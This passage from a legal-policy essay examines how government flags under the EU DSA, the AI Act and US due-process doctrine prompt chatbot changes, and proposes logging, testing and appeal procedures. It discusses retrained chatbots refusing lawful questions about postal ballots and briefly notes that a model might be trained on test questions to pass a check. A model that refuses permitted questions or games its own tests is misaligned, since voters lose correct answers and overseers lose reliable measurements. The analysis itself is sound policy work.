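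Another Commission draft could encourage refusals. The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems according to risk, places heavy duties on systems intended to influence how people vote. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that draft guidelines exclude general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against such use, and give a clear refusal by the chatbot as an example of a safeguard. The example concerns attempts to influence an election, not questions about envelopes. But the experiments on refusal triggers suggest that training a model to refuse one sort of election question can make it refuse others, and a company would have a legal reason to have its chatbot refuse when in doubt.

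### The AI Act's scientific panel

The AI Act also creates reporters for general-purpose models, the large models that can perform many different tasks. The most important is a scientific panel of independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the criteria for models with systemic risk, which face stricter rules. An alert must describe the facts and give reasons.

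Like the Rhode Island commission in *Bantam Books*, the panel cannot punish a company but can report it to a body that can. However, the panel sends its alert to the regulator, so a developer, unlike Max Silverstein, receives no notice that it might feel bound to obey. The AI Office can also decide not to act.

If the Commission does act, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, including through the developer's programming interface or source code. It can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel. Article 93 then lets it ask the developer to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

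Such a request is in substance an order, because a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A developer might offer to have its model decline to discuss a whole subject, and the people who use the model for that subject would have no part in the dialogue.

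A wrong answer about envelopes in one country would almost certainly not justify an alert. The procedure suits the dangerous capabilities that the American and British institutes test for, such as help with cyberattacks. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole, so the panel might have grounds for an alert if a widely used model misinformed voters in many member states.

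Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, but the procedural rules were still in draft two months later. Under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. If the file contained an alert, the developer's own engineers, who would be best placed to find a mistake in the test behind it, might be unable to read it. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish alerts, so the public may not learn of one unless the Commission or the company reveals it.

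### Which routes lead to an order

National authorities can also use Article 9 of the DSA, which covers orders to every kind of intermediary service, search engines included, so it does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a host. But these orders concern "specific items" of illegal content, a phrase that is difficult to apply to generated text. The Court of Justice faced a related problem in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), after a user had insulted an Austrian politician. It held that a national court could order Facebook to remove posts equivalent to one that court had found defamatory, provided Facebook did not have to assess each post independently. A court might similarly order a developer to stop its model from repeating a false accusation. The developer would probably need a filter or more training to comply, and either could block lawful answers about the same person.

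OpenAI receives such orders through an online portal for European authorities, which also accepts "other governmental submissions to remove content". A nonbinding request from an election authority and a binding order can therefore arrive through the same portal, and staff must determine from each document whether they are free to refuse.

| Route | What it can reach | Flag or order? |
|---|---|---|
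| Ordinary notice under Article 16 | A stored item, such as a shared chat | Flag |
| Trusted flagger's notice under Article 22 | An item on an online platform, probably including Grok's public replies | Flag |
| Cooperation with flaggers under Article 35 | Any answer, if the company chooses to retrain | Flag |
| National order under Article 9 | Specific illegal items, and perhaps equivalent statements | Order |
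| Commission decision on systemic risks under the DSA | The design of the service, including its model | Order |
| Scientific panel's alert under the AI Act | The model, if the AI Office takes the matter up | Flag |
| Commission request under Article 93 of the AI Act | The model, up to its withdrawal | Order |

OpenAI could ask the EU courts to annul a Commission order addressed to it. A voter who lost access to lawful answers under that order would find this far harder, because a private person can generally challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually. The EU courts read "individually" narrowly, and millions of other users would have lost the same answers.

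## Safeguards for changes made after a flag

If a changed model stops giving voters correct answers about postal ballots, courts in the EU and the United States will seldom hear their complaints. Most of their protection has to come from the steps that officials and developers take when they change a model. American law already requires officials to take such steps when they stop a benefit or censor a film, and the DSA requires platforms to take them when they remove posts.

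### Hearings, censors and deadlines

How much procedure the due process clauses require depends on the case. George Eldridge received federal disability benefits, at first for chronic anxiety and a strained back. When officials concluded from medical evidence that he could work again and stopped his payments, he argued that they owed him a hearing first. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the justices weighed three things:

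- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge. Officials had sent him their reasons and let him reply in writing, and he could still have a full hearing afterwards. Most such decisions depended on doctors' reports, which are nearly as informative in writing as in person. Extra hearings would also take money that other claimants needed. Critics pointed out that officials had reversed 58.6 percent of the decisions appealed at one stage, though the rate for all decisions was 3.3 percent. The justices treated these figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new medical evidence on appeal.

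By the same reasoning, a dispute about ballot envelopes would not need an oral hearing, because it depends on the text of state law and a court ruling. The risk of error is a bigger problem. The developer's staff confirmed that the flagged answer was wrong, but nobody checked what else the model had stopped answering. One more test would probably have caught the mistake.

The rules for censors are stricter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had shown the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state had conceded that the censors would have approved the film. The Court held that a state may make people submit films to a censor only under certain conditions. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Within a short fixed period, the censor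 must either license the film or go to court, and any ban before the judge rules may only preserve the status quo. The judge must then decide promptly.

Maryland met none of these conditions. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the first ruling took four months and clearing the film took six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported case, but a theatre owner who won might by then have missed the best time to show the film. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Chicago's rules in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), partly because they did not assure a prompt decision by a judge.

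Justice Brennan explained in *Freedman* why few people would fight a censor. A theatre has too little at stake in any one film to justify a long lawsuit, and a distributor can show the film in other states. A developer has even less at stake in what its model says about postal ballots. *Freedman* therefore requires the censor to go to court, so that a theatre owner does not lose merely by failing to sue.

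### When these rules bind a developer

Both cases restrict the government, so they don't require a developer that makes its own decision to give anyone a hearing. They do apply to an official who orders a developer to withdraw an answer, and they would apply to a legislature that made developers submit their chatbots' election answers for approval. It is less clear whether they would apply to the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a city does not need *Freedman* safeguards for park permits that don't depend on what people say in the park. The government would probably argue that a test for cyberattack skills also has nothing to do with expression.

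If a developer retrained its model in response to an election office's flags without reviewing them, and a court treated the result as state action, the developer might itself have to offer notice and a chance to respond. To bring a due process claim, a voter would still have to show a loss of liberty or property, and losing a free chatbot answer may not count as either. The First Amendment would probably be a better basis for a claim.

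The two cases are only a model for an ordinary flag, but much of them is easy to apply. The office should have to show that the answer is wrong, any emergency change should be temporary, and someone other than the office should quickly make the final decision.

### What the DSA gives someone whose post disappears

The DSA places duties of this kind on companies, whether or not the state was involved. Article 14 of the final text published by the Council of the EU requires a service to explain in plain language any restrictions on what users supply, including its use of algorithms and human reviewers. The service must also tell users about significant changes to its terms and enforce them with due regard to fundamental rights. The largest platforms and search engines must publish their terms in the official language of every member state they serve.

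If a host removes a post because it is illegal or breaks the host's terms, Article 17 requires the host to give the person who posted it a clear statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the rule that the post broke, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. Where relevant, it must also disclose whether someone's notice prompted the decision, but it names the sender only where strictly necessary. A person whose post about envelopes was removed might therefore learn that someone had reported it, but not that the report came from an election authority.

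Under Article 20, an online platform must give the author at least six months to complain free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint. Under Article 21, the author can then go to an independent dispute settlement body certified by a national coordinator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform does not have to accept the result, but it pays the fees if the author wins, and the author pays a nominal fee at most.

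These rights have been slow to work in practice. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's systems for reporting posts and challenging decisions were inadequate. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promises to improve them binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

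A person whose question a retrained chatbot refuses gets very little from these articles:

| Right | Author of a removed post | Voter whose question the model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear terms and notice of changes (Article 14) | Yes | Only if the company's terms restrict what users may ask |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Yes, on an online platform | No |
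| Outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | Yes, on an online platform | No |

Article 14 covers every intermediary service, so it applies to ChatGPT as a search engine. But it concerns restrictions on information that users provide. If OpenAI banned questions about postal ballots, it would have to state the ban in its terms. If the model instead learned to avoid the subject, users would still be allowed to ask about it, so OpenAI could leave its terms unchanged.

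Article 17 has the same limit. It applies when a company acts because the user's own information is illegal or breaks the terms, and a question about a return deadline is not illegal and doesn't break them. Husovec (2024) adds a second obstacle in *Fair Moderation Process*, a chapter of a book on the DSA. Almost any change that makes a platform show less of a whole category, such as violent content, reduces the visibility of somebody's post. He thinks the platform owes individual explanations only if it had specific items in mind, for instance because it imported a blacklist, and otherwise owes the public a general disclosure. Retraining a model to avoid a subject is much closer to a general change than to one aimed at specific items.

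The voter's best textual argument is that Article 17 entitles "any affected recipients" to reasons. Husovec notes that this could include people who can no longer watch a removed video, although he suspects that lawmakers meant only authors and those who had sent notices. Even the broad reading concerns a video that another user supplied, whereas OpenAI's model writes its own answers. A user whose post is removed can therefore demand reasons and an appeal, but millions of users cannot when a model stops covering a subject, unless the Commission treats that loss as a systemic risk.

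### A police request about a song

The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) shows how a company can mishandle an official request even when it has a written policy and specialist staff. Drill is a kind of rap, popular among young Black people in Britain, whose performers often boast about violence. In January 2022, an Instagram account with fewer than 1,000 followers posted a 21-second clip of "Secrets Not Safe" by the rapper Chinx (OS). London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta, asking it to review all content containing the track and warning that the track could provoke retaliation between gangs. Meta's specialists decided that the lyrics referred to a 2017 shooting and amounted to a veiled threat, and they removed the clip.

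The user appealed. Meta did not normally allow appeals against its specialists' decisions but permitted this one by mistake. An ordinary reviewer saw nothing wrong with the clip and restored it. Eight days later, after a second police request, Meta removed it again. It also took down 52 other posts containing the track, and an automatic matching system removed another 112. Chinx (OS) lost his account because of the strike for his own post, and Meta permanently deleted the account while the Board was still considering the case. Meta told the user who posted the clip that it had been removed but did not mention the police.

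The Board overturned the removal because it found no good evidence that a reference to a five-year-old shooting threatened anyone. The police had supplied both the complaint and the background that Meta used to judge it. No user had reported the clip, and the full song was still on streaming services with no sign that it had caused violence. An election office has a similar role if a developer relies on it both to report an error and to state the law. But a developer can check a voting rule against a published court ruling, whereas Meta could not easily check what the police knew about gangs.

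Meta's public reports did not cover requests of this kind, so the Board used a freedom of information request to ask the police how many they had sent. The police first reported sending 286 requests about music to social media and streaming companies in a year, then corrected the figure to 992, all concerning drill. The companies removed something in response to 879 of them (89 percent). Meta received 28 and acted on 24. The gap in Meta's reports and the police's initial undercount suggest that neither side's records are enough on their own.

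Two of the Board's seven recommendations concerned Meta's rules on art and threats. The other five concerned procedure:

- officials should fill in a standard form that names the rule broken, explains how, and gives detailed evidence;
- Meta should publish the number of requests by country and agency, including those it rejects;
- it should regularly check its responses to officials for bias;
- users should be able to appeal to the Board against decisions by Meta's specialists;
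- Meta should preserve posts and accounts while the Board investigates.

Meta accepted only part of this. In *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding A Veiled Threat of Violence*, it agreed to make official requests more consistent and to recheck a random sample of them. It also said that it does not typically require people who report posts, including state actors, to provide evidence, so the main weakness of the drill case remains. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta called the recommendation to publish government requests complete, although it had only partly implemented it. It cited reports for the EU and Türkiye and a set of case studies, but no worldwide count of posts it removed under its own rules after officials complained.

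Few people used the new right of appeal. Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board* reports that in August 2024 users could appeal more than 200,000 decisions by its specialists and did so in just over 220 cases, about one in 900. Some of the others may have agreed with the decision, and some may not have noticed the option. Chatbot users would probably object even less often, because a refusal doesn't look like a decision that anyone made. So a developer can't rely on complaints to find collateral refusals and has to look for them itself.

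### Counting official requests

The Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics wrote in 2018 and revised in 2021, ask companies to publish numbers on their moderation, notify affected users and allow appeals. The revised version also asks companies to tell users when a state actor has requested action against their post. It asks them to report how many such requests they received, who sent them, how many they acted on, and whether each relied on the law or on the company's own rules. The principles ask governments to report their requests too, and such reports would have exposed the police's counting error sooner.

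The Global Network Initiative's *GNI urges European Commission to strengthen safeguards against government misuse* (2026) applies similar ideas to trusted flaggers. The group wants platforms to disclose a flagger's government affiliation when they explain their decisions, and flaggers to disclose it in their annual reports. It also wants separate figures for government and non-government flaggers on how often platforms act on or reject their notices.

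The separate figures matter because an average can hide deference to the state. Suppose a developer acts on 450 of 900 flags from charities and 98 of 100 from officials. Its overall rate of about 55 percent would not show that it almost never refuses officials. The separate rates would show this, but not whether officials simply send better flags. To find out, the developer could remove the senders' names from a random sample and ask staff who had not seen the flags to decide them again. If they rejected 20 of the officials' flags instead of two, the sender's name had probably influenced the original decisions.

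### What developers publish

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document on how it wants its models to behave, and has issued dated revisions with a change log since the first version in 2024. Comparing two versions would reveal a new rule against discussing postal ballots, but the developer in the example never wrote such a rule, because the refusals came from training. A document like the Model Spec would still help the voter by showing that the model no longer behaves as its developer says it should.

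Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. It explains the values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them, so it is too general to record a correction about envelopes. Anthropic also publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after somebody changed one without authorisation and Grok started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Published prompts would show a new line about ballots, but not who had asked for it or any changes made through retraining.

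Release notes usually describe retraining in broad terms, such as better writing or fewer errors. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to tell users about updates even when the changes were subtle. It could keep that promise by announcing that an update corrected hundreds of small mistakes, without mentioning that an election office had flagged one of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also report how many government requests for user data they receive, but those figures don't cover requests to change what a model says. Article 15 of the DSA requires all but the smallest intermediary services to publish yearly counts of orders from EU authorities, and hosts must also count notices about illegal content. These counts would not include a polite message about a lawful but mistaken answer, because it is neither an order nor a notice about illegal content.

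No major developer appears to publish a regular record of changes it made after an official flag. The closest examples are OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of fixing security weaknesses that government testers had found, but these accounts concern capabilities rather than opinions or election information. The 42 attorneys general asked companies for something closer to such a record. A record of this kind would also include the developer's response, which the JAWBONE Act's public log leaves out.

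### The envelope flag under a full procedure

Suppose the election office writes to the developer seven weeks before the vote, and the developer has adopted a procedure based on these models.

The developer first logs the flag, with the date, the sender, the exact question and answer, the alleged error and the office's request. If an official phones, an employee records the call in the same log. The office fills in a form that asks for evidence, as the Oversight Board recommended to Meta, and attaches the court ruling on undated envelopes.

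Next, a lawyer confirms that the message is a flag, not an order, and mentions no penalty. Another employee, who does not know who sent the report, reads the ruling and confirms that the chatbot's answer is out of date. Staff then ask the model about envelopes 400 times, in different words and in English and Spanish, and the false rule appears in 62 answers. The developer now has its own reason to act. If the office had complained about an accurate answer that it found unhelpful, the developer would end the process here with a written refusal.

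The developer then looks for the narrowest change that works. It adds the current rule to the system prompt for users who ask about that state, which takes a few hours, and prepares corrected examples for the next round of training. Having the model refuse the subject is the last resort, and a senior employee would have to approve it in writing. Staff label each new training example with the flag's number so they can leave those examples out of a later training run if the model behaves strangely.

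Before releasing the change, the developer measures collateral refusals with a set of harmless questions about requesting, returning and tracking postal ballots. The set must be large enough to detect a small rise in refusals. If two million exchanges a day concern postal voting, as in the earlier calculation, a refusal rate half a percentage point higher would block about 10,000 good answers a day, more than the 9,500 or so false answers that the filter could stop. If the model already refuses 1 percent of harmless questions, the developer needs about 8,000 questions for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 percent, and the questions must not all be rewordings of a few. With only 100 questions, it would expect one refusal before the change and one or two after it, too few to reveal the rise.

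Software can run and score a test of this size. The retrained model in the original example would have failed it immediately. Staff still need to read a sample of the answers, because a model can avoid a question without refusing it. The developer can reject an update without knowing why refusals rose, so it matters much less here that random variation between training runs makes it hard to trace a change to one flag.

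The developer publishes the result within two weeks. With invented figures, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Public entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | State election office, a public body |
| Complaint | Chatbot says officials reject undated postal ballots |
| Legal force | Flag, with no penalty mentioned |
| Developer's finding | Complaint correct; false rule in 62 of 400 test answers |
| Change | New line in the system prompt, published in full; corrected training examples to follow |
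| False rule after the change | 3 of 400 test answers |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 1.0 percent before, 1.1 percent after, with 8,000 questions each time |
| Review date | Four weeks after the election |

Anyone can then object in writing, including a voter, the office, or a charity that uses the model for its helpline. An employee who did not approve the change answers within two weeks, or within three days once voting has begun. If the objector is still dissatisfied, an outside reviewer gives an opinion at the developer's expense. This follows Article 21 but is much faster, since the 90 days allowed there would take the dispute past the election. The developer may reject the opinion but must publish its reasons. The public entry makes it easier to object, because a charity that notices new refusals can look for a recent change on the same subject.

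On the review date, staff repeat both tests and check whether the law has changed again. They delete the line from the system prompt if the model now gives the right answer without it. The corrected examples stay in the training data only if somebody renews them, because they could also become outdated.

### Speed, secrecy, gaming and cost

The seven steps need not all come before the change, which matters when voters are already posting their ballots. The log entry takes minutes and the correction to the system prompt takes hours, and publication, objections and review can follow. In *Freedman*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not impose rigid deadlines and suggested fitting them to the film industry's schedules. For chatbots, the obvious schedule to fit them to is the election calendar.

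Secrecy is a better reason to vary the procedure, because an entry describing an unfixed security weakness could help attackers, and police may need to keep an investigation quiet. The developer can publish that it received a security flag and changed the model, then add the details once the fix is in place. In the meantime, an independent auditor could see the full record, or a summary if the material is classified. Election rules are public, so secrecy would not justify an exception in the envelope example.

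Publishing names can also expose reporters to retaliation, as the American visa bans on HateAid's leaders showed. A developer could name public bodies but list a private hotline only by type, unless the hotline agreed to be named. The developer should still disclose any government funding or designation, because readers need to know the state's role more than the names of the hotline's staff.

Some people will try to avoid or exploit the procedure. Meta has said that it cannot identify a police officer who uses the ordinary reporting button, and an official could use a chatbot's button in the same way to stay off the record. Developers can ask senders to declare an official role, and governments can require their staff to do so, but neither would stop a determined official. A campaign could also flood the developer with identical objections. Staff could answer those together, since the number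 of objections is weak evidence of whether the change was right. The developer might train the model on the test questions to pass its own test, so an outsider should write some of the questions and replace them regularly.

The full procedure would be too burdensome to apply to every user's thumbs-down, so it should apply when a public authority or another designated reporter has prompted a change in what the model says about a lawful subject. Correcting a date needs a one-line entry and a short test, while dropping a whole subject needs the full procedure. This follows *Mathews*, under which more procedure is due when more is at stake, and Husovec agrees to a limited extent that the DSA should scale users' rights in this way. Small developers could have lighter duties, as small companies do under the DSA, although a small company's model may have many users if larger firms build it into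 their products.

Another objection is that good procedure makes official influence look respectable. In *Freedman*, Justice William O. Douglas agreed with the result but would have allowed no film censorship, however quick the review. His objection would be strong against a procedure for approving what chatbots may say, but it is weaker against a record of flags, because officials will contact developers anyway and without a record nobody else will know.

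### Emergencies

A developer can justify acting before it has checked everything if waiting a day or two would probably cause serious, irreversible harm. Examples include a chatbot that wrongly tells voters on election day that the polls have closed, and a model that has begun giving usable instructions for an attack. The false rule about envelopes would not normally qualify seven weeks before a vote, because the developer has time to test a correction.

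Even in an emergency, the developer should log the flag immediately and choose the narrowest measure. For the election-day error, it could replace the answer with a link to the official polling hours. Refusing all voting questions for a few hours would be defensible only if the link did not work. The measure should expire automatically, perhaps after 72 hours, unless someone who did not approve it has seen evidence that it is still necessary.

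The drill case shows why the expiry date matters. The police described an urgent risk of violence, and Meta may have had reason to act quickly on the first day. But the matching system was still removing copies of the clip seven months later, and by then Meta could have asked the police what evidence they had.
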